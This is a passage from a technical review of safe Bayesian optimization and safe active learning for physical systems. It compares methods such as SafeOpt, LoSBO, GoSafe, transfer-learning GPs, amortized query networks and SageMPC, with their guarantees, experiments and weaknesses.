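Fiedler and colleagues tested the usual shortcut of setting β = 2. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements from each. The GP used the correct kernel. An average of 2,727 data sets per function produced bounds that the function violated somewhere, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

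That standard deviation is close to 4,453, the largest possible for this average, so many functions must have violated their bounds either almost never or almost always. The set-up may explain part of this. According to the paper, the measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the data the bounds are ±2, so a function that exceeds 2 there violates them whatever the measurements were.

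A violated bound does harm only if the learner acts on it, so the team also ran SafeOpt. The 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 mentioned earlier came from the worst of 100 functions. Averaged over all 100, 3.95% of runs included an unsafe query. The table compares SafeOpt with β = 2, SafeOpt with the computable multiplier (Real-β-SafeOpt), and LoSBO, which does not use the GP for safety. Performance is the value at the recommended input, measured from the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible.

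| Method | Runs that did not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Computable β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Computable β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Computable β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

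In the second row, where B was four times too low, the average failure rate of 0.86% still met the team's target of δ = 0.01, but more than one run in eight was unsafe on the worst function. The kind of guarantee matters because someone who tunes thousands of similar machines might accept the average, while the owner of a single machine might have the one with the worst function.

Even β = 2 did reasonably well by the Bayesian standard. For 20 queries, the length of these runs, the union bound guarantees only that at most 46% of runs are unsafe. (SafeOpt's Lipschitz test adds some caution of its own.)

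Setting B to the correct norm prevented every failure, but nearly a third of the runs never started, presumably because the bounds were too wide to certify any new input as safe. Doubling B for extra safety raised that share to more than two thirds. An engineer who does not know the norm therefore cannot simply choose a very large B.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, needs a Lipschitz constant L for g and a strict limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y_n at x_n, it enlarges the safe set to

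$$S_n=S_{n-1}\cup\{x:\;y_n-E-L\,d(x_n,x)\ge 0\}$$

If the measurement y_n is off by at most E, the true g(x_n) is at least y_n − E, and g can fall by at most L per unit of distance from x_n. When inputs with g ≥ 0 are safe, L = 2 and E = 0.1, a reading of 1.2 means that every input within 0.55 of x_n is safe. If both constants are right, no query is unsafe, so the guarantee is not probabilistic.

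The GP still determines which certified input to query, but its errors can no longer cause failures, so the engineer can tune β during the campaign like any other setting. An active learner could use the same safe set and query the certified input where σ_f is largest.

SafeOpt's proof that the learner eventually explores the whole reachable region does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, although they observed none. An input just inside the safety limit can also return a reading below zero and trigger an emergency stop, so the researchers set E to twice the true noise limit in their tests, which reduces exploration somewhat.

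Normally distributed noise has no strict limit. If its standard deviation is 0.1 and the engineer sets E = 0.3, each reading has a 0.13% chance of being too high by more than E. Over 25 readings, the chance of this happening at least once is about 3%.

*A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) uses a Lipschitz constant and allows normally distributed noise. It replaces the GP with a weighted average of nearby readings and subtracts a margin for slope and noise. With L = 2, noise of 0.1, δ = 0.01 and an averaging distance of 0.1, the margin is 0.65 after one reading at an input and 0.35 after ten. The proof derives this margin for one input at one time, but the safety theorem needs it to hold at all inputs and times. A union bound would close this gap but moderately increase the margin. For a grid of 1,000 inputs and 25 rounds, the margin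 after ten readings would rise from 0.35 to about 0.45.

### Can engineers know the Lipschitz constant any better?

The comparison in the table favours LoSBO in one respect. Fiedler and colleagues tried values of B that were wrong by a factor of two or four, but they always gave LoSBO a Lipschitz constant L about 10% above the true value. The case for LoSBO therefore depends on whether engineers can find L more easily than B.

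Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can sometimes obtain a Lipschitz constant, which limits a function's rate of change, from physics or a detailed simulation. They know of no way to derive a limit on the RKHS norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) suggests using a sensitivity analysis or simulation data, and assigns a separate constant to each safety function. Baumann and colleagues also find the Lipschitz constant more intuitive than the norm. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), however, in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider it about as hard to estimate as the norm.

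Measurements can't confirm either constant. If two readings differ by more than L allows, after subtracting the possible noise, L is too low. But the function could still be steeper between or beyond the readings, however many of them are consistent with L. Fiedler and colleagues add that estimating L on the real machine would require queries already known to be safe.

Whether an engineer can find a usable Lipschitz constant L seems to depend on the machine. It is probably possible for the fuel system, because physics limits how fast rail pressure can rise with pump setting. It is much harder for controllers near instability. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a factor a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the state shrinks to about 0.00005 of its initial size if a = 0.9999, but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. A Lipschitz constant large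 enough to cover this jump would barely let the learner try inputs beyond those already known to be safe, while a smaller one would be unsafe near the point of instability.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and try to estimate it during the campaign. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise and computes the norm of each. It then sets B to roughly the 92nd percentile of these norms with their settings, or to the value given by a neural network trained on artificial functions if that is higher. They also compute separate norms for small regions around the data, because g is often most irregular in the failure region, which the learner should avoid anyway.

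The estimate of the norm was too low for two of the 200 artificial functions used to test it. On a real pendulum balanced by a rotating arm, the algorithm improved the controller over 30 queries, none of them unsafe. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The settings allow a 10% chance of underestimating the norm and a 1% chance of misleading noise, so the guaranteed probability of a safe campaign is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

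The proof also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts them essentially in the Bayesian setting. Measurements can only give a lower bound on a norm. For example, g(0) = 2 implies a norm of at least 2, but g could have a narrow dip between any two measurements and an enormous norm. The data can't rule out such a dip, so the proof relies on the procedure that generates the random functions to do so.

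### Noise that does not fit the model

The formula for β multiplies B by the whole standard deviation σ_g, even where most of the remaining uncertainty comes from noise. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) separate the uncertainty due to noise from the uncertainty due to limited exploration, and apply B only to the second. For example, after 25 readings at one input, with B = 10, noise of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the error bound on g at that input is ±0.28 under the older formula and ±0.11 under the new one, if the new bound has to hold over a grid of 100 inputs and 25 rounds.

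The improvement depends on knowing the tails of the noise distribution. If they are like a normal distribution's, the bound in this example multiplies the noise by about 5.3. If the engineer knows only the variance, the multiplier is about 707 and the allowed error rises to ±14, which would be too large to certify any input as safe.

Teutsch and colleagues also cover correlated noise, though their bounds still require a known B. If the sensor has a constant offset, for example, all 25 readings share the same error and averaging does not reduce it. A GP that assumes independent noise would give a standard deviation of 0.02 at that input when the real error is around 0.1. In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) derive a tight bound for several outputs at once when the noise has a strict limit. The bound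 has the same form as an ordinary GP interval, so it fits easily into existing optimisation software.

### Kernel settings that change during the campaign

All the proofs for fixed functions take the kernel as given, while most practical systems re-estimate its length scale after each measurement. Changing the length scale also changes the norm of g. Suppose g is a single bump with the shape of a squared-exponential kernel, height 1 and length scale ℓ_g. If the GP uses a kernel with length scale ℓ, the squared norm of the bump is

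$$\|g\|^2=\frac{\ell_g^2}{\ell\sqrt{2\ell_g^2-\ell^2}}$$

With the correct length scale, the norm is 1. It rises to 1.7 if ℓ is 1.39 times the correct value, and is infinite if ℓ is more than √2 (about 1.41) times the correct value. So if an engineer overestimates the length scale by half, no finite B is valid.

Fiedler and colleagues tested a length scale four times too long, using a rougher kernel. They report unsafe queries in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, because the average can't exceed the worst case, but either one implies a failure rate above 9% on some function when the target was 1%. Replacing the rough kernel with a squared exponential of the same length scale made little difference to performance, so an error in the length scale seems to matter more than the choice of kernel family.

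Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer cite these results and accept that changing the kernel settings affects safety, particularly with few data, but they still prefer to re-estimate them. Schillinger's fuel-system simulations support this preference. Settings fixed after five measurements led to far more failures than settings re-estimated with a capped length scale.

The theorems require a correct kernel from the start, which an engineer with a new machine does not have. Re-estimating the kernel will usually improve a bad first guess, but no theorem limits the number of failures while the guess is still bad. This is less of a problem for the target function f, because the learner can re-estimate its kernel repeatedly without affecting the estimated safe set. For the safety function g, a cap on the length scale or a Lipschitz test keeps an optimistic estimate from certifying distant inputs as safe.

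### Letting failures adjust β

Another approach is to correct β from the failures that actually occur. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method of this kind, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, which uses a technique called online conformal prediction. The engineer chooses an acceptable long-run share of unsafe queries. After each query the method updates a running excess, and β rises and falls with it:

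$$\text{excess}_{n+1}=\text{excess}_1+\eta\,n\,(\text{share of unsafe queries so far}-\text{target share})$$

η controls how fast β adjusts. With a target of 5%, one unsafe query raises the excess as much as 19 safe queries lower it. The method doesn't require B or a correct kernel.

The method's drawback is that it learns from failures. A 5% target permits an average of 1.25 unsafe queries in a campaign of 25, and if β starts too low, the method raises it only after a failure. That is acceptable for a controller test that an automatic cut-out can stop, but not when a single failure would break the machine.

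### How many extra queries safety costs

This question has a clear theoretical answer only for simpler problems, in which the learner must find the best safe option rather than a model of f. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies a finite set of options whose value and safety are both linear functions of known features. In the worst case, the number of measurements grows as d²/ε² with or without safety constraints, where d is the number of features and ε is the required accuracy. The paper's algorithm rules out an option by showing either that it is unsafe or that a safe option is better, whichever is easier to show.

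The guarantee from Camilleri and colleagues covers only the final answer, which must be safe to within ε. The learner may query unsafe options while it explores, so the guarantee does not protect a machine that unsafe inputs could damage. Camilleri and colleagues name safety during exploration as an open problem for their setting.

Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, do require every query to be safe. A researcher compares several drugs and chooses both the drug and the dose for each test. A dose a of drug i has an average effect aθ_i and an average side effect aμ_i, which must stay below a limit. Let r_i = θ_i/μ_i be the effect per unit of side effect, let r_* be the same ratio for the best drug, and let Δ_i be the difference between the best safe effects of the two drugs. With no other cap on the dose and noise of variance 1, the expected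 number of tests is at least

$$\frac23\,\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\sum_{i\ne *}\frac{1+r_*^2+r_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}$$

The 1 in the numerator accounts for the ordinary task of showing that a drug is worse. The other two terms account for finding where the safe doses end. For two drugs with ratios of 2 and 1, the numerator is 6, so learning the safety limits makes the bound six times as large.

Moving up cautiously from a low starting dose adds little to this. The bound holds even for a researcher who may use any safe dose from the beginning, and an algorithm that certifies each dose as safe before testing it nearly matches the bound. If the limit is 1, the true side effect is 1 per unit of dose and the first dose is 0.1, the algorithm's certified dose is typically 0.17 after the first round, then 0.40, 0.76 and 0.92 after the next three. Each round needs about four times as many tests as the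 one before. For responses that increase with the dose but are not linear, Wang and colleagues have to allow tests slightly beyond the limit.

Linearity makes these problems easy because a test at a low dose gives information about every higher dose. With a GP, the learner has to move outward in steps, and in the one-observation example with β = 2, each step covers less than one length scale of g. Neither paper gives a bound for learning f throughout a region this way. When f varies faster than g, safety may require few extra queries, because the measurements needed to learn f are already close enough together to certify the next ones. If f varies five times more slowly than g, the learner may need at least five times as many measurements along a line as learning f alone would require.

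## Using earlier data and physical knowledge (2021 to 2026)

A learner with an ordinary kernel can certify inputs as safe only near its own measurements, so it never reaches a second safe region across a wide gap. Several methods published since 2021 address this limit by adding resources such as data from a similar machine or a controller that can stop a dangerous experiment in time.

### Why the second region stays closed

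With common kernels, the covariance between g at two inputs falls towards zero as the inputs move apart. Li and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose the learner has n measurements with noise variance τ², and c is an upper limit on the covariance between g at a new input x and g at any measured input. Then

$$P\big(g(x)\ge 0\big)\ \le\ \Phi\left(\frac{nc/\tau^2}{\sqrt{s^2-nc^2/\tau^2}}\right)$$

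The theorem assumes a prior mean of zero, normal noise, readings whose squares average at most 1, and a prior variance s² of at most 1. The kernel must depend only on the displacement between two inputs and fade with distance, which excludes a cosine kernel, for example. The limit c must also be small enough to keep the expression under the root positive.

In the example from the first section, where two safe regions lie more than 0.7 apart, n is 10 and τ² is 0.01. At c = 0.002 the numerator is 2 and the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the probability of safety is at most about Φ(2), the level that β = 2 requires. The fitted kernel has a length scale of 0.126. Its covariance falls to 0.002 at about 4.5 length scales, so the limit is 0.56.

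Extra measurements barely extend this limit. For a squared-exponential kernel with s = 1 and the same noise, the limit is 3.5 length scales with 10 measurements, 4.1 with 100 and 4.7 with 1,000. These are upper bounds, and real learners get much less far. In the one-observation example, the learner measured a value of 2 and could certify inputs only up to 0.83 length scales away. Learners get even less far near a gap, because g falls towards zero there and the GP extrapolates the decline.

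The theorem holds for every acquisition function, so a better choice of safe queries will not let the learner reach the second region. A longer length scale would extend the limit, but if the true function varies faster than that length scale implies, the learner would also certify unsafe inputs as safe.

### Borrowing data from a similar system

Engineers have often already tested a related system, such as an earlier engine in the same series or a simulator. Li and colleagues call the related system the source and the new machine the target. Source data from a simulation can include failures.

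Their method fits one GP to both systems. In its simplest form, called a hierarchical GP, the target's safety function is the source's plus a difference:

$$g(x)=g_{\text{source}}(x)+d(x)$$

The two terms on the right have independent GP priors with kernels k_s and k_d. The covariance is k_s + k_d between two inputs on the target and k_s for any other pair. The learner models f in the same way.

Suppose plentiful source data show that g_source is 1.5 at an input in the second region, and the fitted standard deviation of d is 0.3. If the target has no measurements nearby, the joint model predicts g = 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lower bound at β = 2 is 0.9, so the learner may query there immediately. A GP fitted to the target alone would predict 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In general, the learner can certify a distant input if the source's safety value there is at least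 β times the standard deviation of d.

The acquisition function adds the entropies of f and g, which is equivalent to maximising σ_f σ_g. It therefore partly rewards expanding the certified region, without needing a separate weight. In the earlier case where f varies ten times as fast as g, the product is about 0.71 at the edge of the certified interval and 0.38 at 0.4. Li and colleagues use the same score for single-task learning, which has no source data, so the comparison isolates the effect of transfer.

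A joint GP normally has to process a matrix covering all source and target measurements each time it tries new kernel parameters. Li and colleagues fit the source's kernel parameters first and then fix them. They can then factorise the source's block of the matrix once and reuse it throughout the campaign. With N source and n target measurements, the work for each later factorisation falls from the order of (N + n)³ to

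$$N^2n+Nn^2+n^3$$

For N = 500 and n = 120, that is about a sixth of the computation, ignoring constant factors. In a test on engine data of this size, the last model fit took 9.6 seconds instead of 125, while single-task learning took 4.7.

The shortcut works only if the source parameters can be determined from the source data alone. This condition holds for the hierarchical GP but not for the more flexible model that Li and colleagues also tried, which treats both systems as weighted sums of shared hidden functions. On an engine problem with 13 inputs, the last fit took more than 70 minutes with the flexible model and 19 seconds with the fast hierarchical version.

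### How much the source data helped

The experiments used β = 2, which permits a 2.3% risk per query. A safe region counted as reached if at least one query fell in it. The table compares the fast hierarchical version with single-task learning.

| Problem | Safe regions reached, transfer | Safe regions reached, single-task | Unsafe queries, transfer | Unsafe queries, single-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
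| Random functions, 1 input | 1.79 | 1 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Random functions, 2 inputs | 2.77 | 1.29 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Branin test function, 2 inputs | 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Hartmann test function, 3 inputs | not counted | not counted | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Engine emissions, 13 inputs | not counted | not counted | 6.4% | 4.6% |

On the first three problems, transfer covered far more of the safe area and had a lower error for f. The errors differ partly because the test points came from all the safe regions, including those the single-task learner never entered. The single-task average of 1.29 is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out crossing wide gaps.

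Single-task learning eventually covered the whole safe area on the Hartmann function and a two-input engine problem, but it needed more queries. All queries on that engine problem were safe. The source data came from the same prototype engine under different conditions, and the experiment used a GP fitted to the recordings in place of the engine.

The emissions problem used recordings from two related engines. The learner had 500 measurements from the source engine, started with 20 from the target engine and made 200 queries. Transfer learning mapped the safe region with far fewer queries than the single-task method, but its final hydrocarbon model was about as good. Both methods exceeded the permitted risk, transfer learning by a factor of almost three. Li and colleagues updated the kernel parameters only every 50 queries on this problem, which may have contributed to the excess risk.

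Li and colleagues also tested a 2022 method by Rothfuss and colleagues that learns a prior for the target's GP from the source data and then keeps that prior fixed. The method mostly stayed in the first safe region, and 23.5% of its queries on the emissions problem were unsafe. They suggest that a single source may not be enough for this approach, which usually learns from several.

### When the source misleads

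The joint model certifies distant inputs by assuming that the difference d between the two systems behaves the same way there as near the seed. Suppose the new engine has a resonance in the second region that the old one lacked, so g is −0.5 where the source's value was 1.5. If the standard deviation of d is 0.3, the true value is 6.7 standard deviations below the prediction, and the learner queries the input because the model gives it a high probability of being safe. A single-task learner would have taken smaller steps as g fell, but a learner that jumps to a new region doesn't observe that decline.

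Li and colleagues discuss a source uncorrelated with the target. If the joint kernel includes a single-task kernel as a special case, the learner may fall back to single-task performance. Otherwise it may model the target poorly. The fast hierarchical version lacks this special case because it always includes the source function in its model of the target. It can compensate only by increasing the variance of d, which makes the learner cautious again, but only if the data near the seed reveal the mismatch.

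The experiments test this risk only mildly. Li and colleagues drew each pair of random functions from a joint GP in which source and target are related in the same way across the whole domain, so measurements near the seed were representative. For the first three problems in the table, they also kept only cases where each safe region of the target overlapped a safe region of the source. They dropped this requirement in a further test on the Branin function, where three source systems gave clearly better results than one.

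An engineer could guard against a misleading source by setting a minimum for the standard deviation of d. With a minimum of 0.8 and β = 2, a source value of 1.5 would no longer be enough for the learner to accept an input. However, the learner would also reject many distant inputs that are safe.

### Trying risky settings with a backup controller

Transfer helps only if someone has tested a similar system. *GoSafe* relies instead on its backup controllers, which have time to take over because a bad controller does not topple a pendulum instantly.

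To decide when to switch, the learner needs to know which controllers are safe from which states. GoSafe therefore certifies pairs of a controller and a starting state. The safety value of a pair is the smallest margin to any limit during the run. The algorithm has three stages and always carries out the first one that can still make progress.

1. Run SafeOpt on the controllers, always starting from the normal state.
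2. Expand the certified set of pairs by also starting from other states. This shows where a backup controller could take over.
3. Try the most uncertain controllers, including uncertified ones, from a certified starting state. If the system reaches the edge of the states from which a certified controller can recover, switch to that controller and record the trial as interrupted.

If an uncertified controller completes its run without interruption, GoSafe adds it to the certified set and returns to the first stage to explore around it. An interrupted controller might have been safe, so the algorithm may retry it after certifying more states. Skipping the second stage would cause many needless interruptions, because few states would have a known backup.

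With high probability, GoSafe breaks no safety limit in any stage. The proof requires a safe seed, Lipschitz constants for the safety functions and a known bound on their norm. GoSafe finds the best controller overall only if that controller's run stays within the states that the backups cover. It would interrupt every run of a good controller that takes the system far outside those states before settling.

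The computer must also measure the system's full state throughout each run and be able to intervene, which rules out cases such as drug dosing, where no intervention is possible after the patient receives the dose. The second stage requires starting the system from different states. The sensor must also be fast enough. If a pressure can rise by 20 MPa per second and the computer reads it 50 times per second, the pressure can rise by 0.4 MPa between readings. The switch to the backup must therefore happen at least 0.4 MPa below the limit, with extra room for any rise after the backup takes over, so an automatic cut-out that acts at the limit itself would be too late.

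On the real pendulum described earlier, GoSafe spent 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second before it began the global search. Most trials in that search were interrupted, but the pole never fell. An optimiser that weights its score by the probability of safety found a similarly good controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. It needed over a hundred fewer trials than GoSafe, but it used a longer length scale to explore faster, so the numbers of trials are not strictly comparable.

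The second stage is the main obstacle for larger systems, because each state variable adds a dimension to the space of pairs. The *GoSafe* paper suggests fixing one good controller while exploring starting states, or stopping the stage early. In 2023, Sukhija and colleagues published GoSafeOpt, a successor meant to scale to larger systems.

An active learner could use the same scheme by querying the most uncertain certified pair in the first stage. It would lose less information than an optimiser does when a trial is interrupted. GoSafe records 0 for both performance and safety when the backup takes over, but a learner that models the whole trajectory could keep all the readings up to that moment.

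### Training a network to propose the queries

Transfer learning and backup controllers extend the region a learner can reach, but the learner still has to refit its GPs and search the estimated safe set before each query, which leaves the test bench idle. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, move this computation ahead of the campaign by training a neural network on simulated campaigns. On the real machine, the network takes the measurements so far as input and immediately outputs the next query. "Amortized" means that the computation used for training is spread over all later uses.

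The training needs no data from real machines. It repeats four steps.

1. Draw many random pairs of functions f and g from GPs with varying kernel parameters, and place a few initial measurements near the centre of the domain.
2. Let the network choose a sequence of queries for each pair, showing it the noisy results after every query.
3. Score each sequence for information and safety.
4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the average score.

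Each random function is a sum of 100 waves, so evaluating it at any input the network selects takes little computation. The prior mean of g is positive at the centre and falls towards the edges, so most simulated campaigns start with safe data. The network also receives the number of queries left, so it can plan ahead. For example, with two queries on the interval from 0 to 1, it can select 1/3 and 2/3 instead of starting in the middle.

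For a sequence of T queries with results y₁ to y_T, the score before averaging is

$$-\log p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid \text{initial data})\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\max(\alpha,\,p_t)$$

divided by the total number of measurements. The first term is large when the results were hard to predict, so it rewards informative queries. In the second, p_t is the probability, calculated from the GP before query t, that its safety reading will be negative. A lower risk raises the score until p_t reaches the permitted level α, which is 0.05 in the experiments. Below that level, extra caution earns nothing. With α set to zero, safety dominated the training, and the resulting networks chose safer queries but produced worse models of f.

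The score does not rule out any query. Raising a query's risk from 5% to 50% lowers its score by log 10, or about 2.3. A reading with ten times the standard deviation raises the score by the same amount on average, so the riskier query would then score the same as the safer one. At twenty times the standard deviation, even a query certain to fail would score the same as the one with 5% risk. Ratios this large can occur in the simulated campaigns when the noise is low. The training objective is therefore closer to the weighted scores of constrained optimisation than to the strict cap of Schreiter and colleagues.

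### Speed, accuracy and safety of the network

Li and colleagues tested the networks on five tasks, with five runs each. The tasks were two artificial functions, aerodynamic data from a rocket booster, engine measurements with three inputs, and the fuel system with seven inputs. The baselines used GPs and required each query to be safe with 95% probability.

On the fuel system, the network took less than 0.1 seconds per query. The quickest GP baseline, which uses a pretrained network to set its kernel parameters, took about 8.4 seconds. Across all five tasks, the new method was 10 to 600 times faster than the baselines. Its error was similar to that of ordinary safe active learning on three tasks and slightly higher on the other two, an artificial function and the fuel system. It had lower error than random safe queries on all five tasks. On every task, more than 95% of its queries were safe.

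Training took 2.5 hours for two inputs and 12 hours for seven on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Compared with ordinary GPs, the time saved exceeds the training time after roughly 45 to 75 campaigns. This number matters less when a slow query would make the experiment impossible. One network also works for any system with the same number of inputs, provided the system resembles the simulated ones.

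The fuel-system result depends on favourable conditions. Li and colleagues chose the range of simulated length scales to suit that system. They also let the learner pick any of a million prepared four-step histories, so it never had to drive the engine safely from one history to the next. The initial data came from the centre of the domain, where the simulated functions are usually safe. An engine whose only known safe settings were in a corner of the domain, at low speed and low pressure, would be less like the training examples.

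### What remains of the guarantee

Li and colleagues state that their method gives no theoretical safety guarantee. They add that the guarantees of other methods usually assume well-chosen kernel parameters, which real applications rarely have. This is a fair point about the practical difference, but ordinary safe active learning rejects any query that its model predicts to be too risky, while the network's proposals go to the machine without that check.

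The engineer can still estimate the average failure rate over simulated machines. If 3,000 simulated campaigns ran without a failure, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one simulated campaign in a thousand fails. This conclusion would hold for a real machine only if that machine behaved like one drawn at random from the simulator. Networks trained with α = 0.05 are unlikely to pass such a test, because a 5% rate of unsafe queries would mean five in a campaign of 100.

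A GP could check each proposal before the machine runs it. This would restore the usual guarantee, under the usual assumptions, and still avoid the slow search, because the GP would evaluate one input instead of a million. The engineer would need a rule for rejected proposals, such as querying the nearest input that passes.

The reliability of an explicit safety check depends on the model it uses. Li and colleagues also tested baselines that kept the check but replaced the GP with a pretrained neural predictor. On the two artificial functions, these baselines either learned poorly or chose unsafe queries.

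### Learning a differential equation

Physical knowledge can also extend what a learner infers from each measurement. Many systems follow a differential equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)$$

where x is the system's state and f says how the state changes from moment to moment. In *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations*, from December 2024, the GP models f itself. An engineer who knows some terms of the equation could keep them and use the GP for the rest, although in the paper's first experiment the GP had to learn the entire right-hand side.

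The learner cannot measure f directly. Each query sets a starting state. The system then runs from that state, and the learner receives noisy readings of x at N fixed times.

1. Draw K complete random functions f from the GP.
2. For each candidate starting state, solve the differential equation once with every drawn function. This gives K possible trajectories.
3. Estimate the probability of safety as the share of trajectories that stay within the limits at all N times, and discard candidates below the required level.
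4. Among the rest, choose the starting state whose readings would have the highest entropy.

To estimate the entropy, the learner adds noise to each trajectory x^m to get simulated readings y^m, and computes

$$H\approx-\frac1K\sum_{m=1}^{K}\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{l=1}^{K}\mathcal N\big(y^m;\,x^l,\,\tau^2I\big)\right)$$

The entropy is high when the trajectories are far apart compared with the noise. Ranking candidates by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by information gain about f, because once f is known only the noise remains uncertain, and the noise is the same for every starting state.

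With the differential equation, predictions depend less on the distance between inputs. If the system passes through state B on its way from A, one run from A also shows what would happen from B, however far apart they are. An ordinary GP that maps starting states to outcomes would treat two distant starts as unrelated. The GP for f is still local, though, and gives little information about states that no trajectory has come near.

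The equation also changes what the learner assumes without data. An ordinary safety GP gives unexplored inputs a 50% chance of being safe, whereas a prior mean of zero for f means that the state is expected to stay where it is. Suppose a state variable starts at 0, must stay between −4 and 4 for 3 time units, and moves at an unknown constant velocity with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It has about an 82% chance of staying within the limits. This prior may be reasonable if the engineer knows typical speeds, but underestimating them would make unexplored states look safer than they are.

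The first experiment used those limits for both variables of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a system that swings back and forth. (The printed equation has (1 − x₁)² where the standard oscillator has 1 − x₁².) In results averaged over five runs, the learner started with one trajectory and needed two or three more to get a good model. Choosing starting states at random required many more. The learner also identified which starting states are safe faster than random selection did. Results were similar on the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe populations of predators and prey.

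The paper does not report how many trajectories were unsafe, so these experiments are better evidence for the information score than for the safety test. Like the test for ramps, this one checks safety only at the measurement times and needs many random trajectories when the safety level is strict. The method also assumes that the experimenter can start the system in any state, but an engine has to be driven to that state first, through others that may be unsafe.

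## Collecting data safely under feedback control (2022 to 2026)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall and has no room to swerve, a crash is already unavoidable, even though a safety function g that measures the distance to the wall is still positive. Checking g only at points along a planned ramp would miss this danger, because the crash happens after the ramp ends.

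A learner that steers a moving system therefore needs returnability, which means that every plan must end in a state from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, any standstill in a certified area would meet this condition. SafeMDP imposed a similar condition on a rover moving between the tiles of a map. Newer methods handle systems that move continuously. They often use model predictive control, in which a computer plans a short sequence of control moves, carries out the first part, then plans again from the new state.

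### Known dynamics and unknown obstacles

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, assume that the learner knows exactly how its controls move the system but not where the obstacles are. It measures g, with noise, at states it visits. As in SafeOpt, it keeps the tightest lower and upper bounds, l(x) and u(x), that its GP has given for g at each state x. These define two sets:

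$$S^{p}=\{x: l(x)\ge 0\},\qquad S^{o}=\{x: u(x)-\varepsilon\ge 0\}$$

The pessimistic set S^p is the estimated safe set. The optimistic set S^o contains the states that could still be safe by a margin of ε, where ε is the accuracy to which the learner must know g.

The learner also needs a home set inside S^p, where a controller can keep the system and move it safely between any two states. The home set may grow during the campaign but never shrinks. A state is reachable and returnable within a set S if some trajectory of limited duration starts in the home set, passes through that state and returns to the home set without leaving S. Each round has four steps.

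1. Find a state that is reachable and returnable within S^p and has u(x) − l(x) ≥ ε. Stop if there is none.
2. Move to the start of the planned trajectory and follow it to that state.
3. Measure g there and update the GP.
4. Follow the rest of the trajectory back to the home set, and return to step 1.

The learner can collect data at any state that is uncertain enough. Earlier proofs required the most uncertain state, which a vehicle might reach only by a long detour.

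The procedure has to stop because every measurement removes a minimum amount of uncertainty. If γ_n is the most information that n measurements could provide, then

$$n\,\varepsilon^2\le \frac{8}{\ln(1+\tau^{-2})}\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n$$

For common kernels, the right-hand side grows more slowly than n, so the inequality fails once n is large enough. With τ and ε both 0.1, the inequality allows at most 173β²γ measurements. SafeOpt's bound has an extra factor for the number of grid points. The new bound is still loose. With β = 3 and γ = 10, it allows about 15,600 measurements, while a simulated car in the paper's hardest test made 146.

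When the learner stops, the certified region also includes, with high probability, every state that the system can reach and return from while g stays at least ε. If a trajectory within the optimistic set left the pessimistic set, l would be 0 and u would be at least ε at the point where it left. That point would still be uncertain enough to measure, so the learner would not have stopped. The same argument shows that measurements at the boundary are enough, and a version that uses a known Lipschitz constant samples only expanders near the boundary.

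This reasoning fails if the system cannot approach the boundary and turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can only rotate counter-clockwise, with an unsafe angle ahead. By the time the pendulum is close enough to detect the danger, it can no longer avoid it. The theorem excludes such systems. It generally covers cars and drones, although the proof for them assumes unlimited controls. To handle real limits, the paper suggests treating the controls as part of the state.

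The algorithm learns only g. To also learn a separate target function f, it could accept any state where the interval for either function is at least ε wide. The same counting argument would limit the total number of measurements.

### Exploring only as far as the goal requires

A robot that only has to reach a destination can skip much of this exploration. In the goal-directed version, the learner finds the best resting state it could reach and return from within the optimistic set, and does the same for the pessimistic set. If the pessimistic choice is at least as good, the learner goes there and stops exploring. Otherwise it measures g at a certified state where g is still uncertain and that is close to the optimistic choice, much as GoOSE does.

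The full algorithm, SageMPC, also replans immediately after each measurement instead of returning home first. This is safe because the unused part of the previous plan still leads to the home set. If no sufficiently informative state is within reach, the learner follows that route home and starts again from there.

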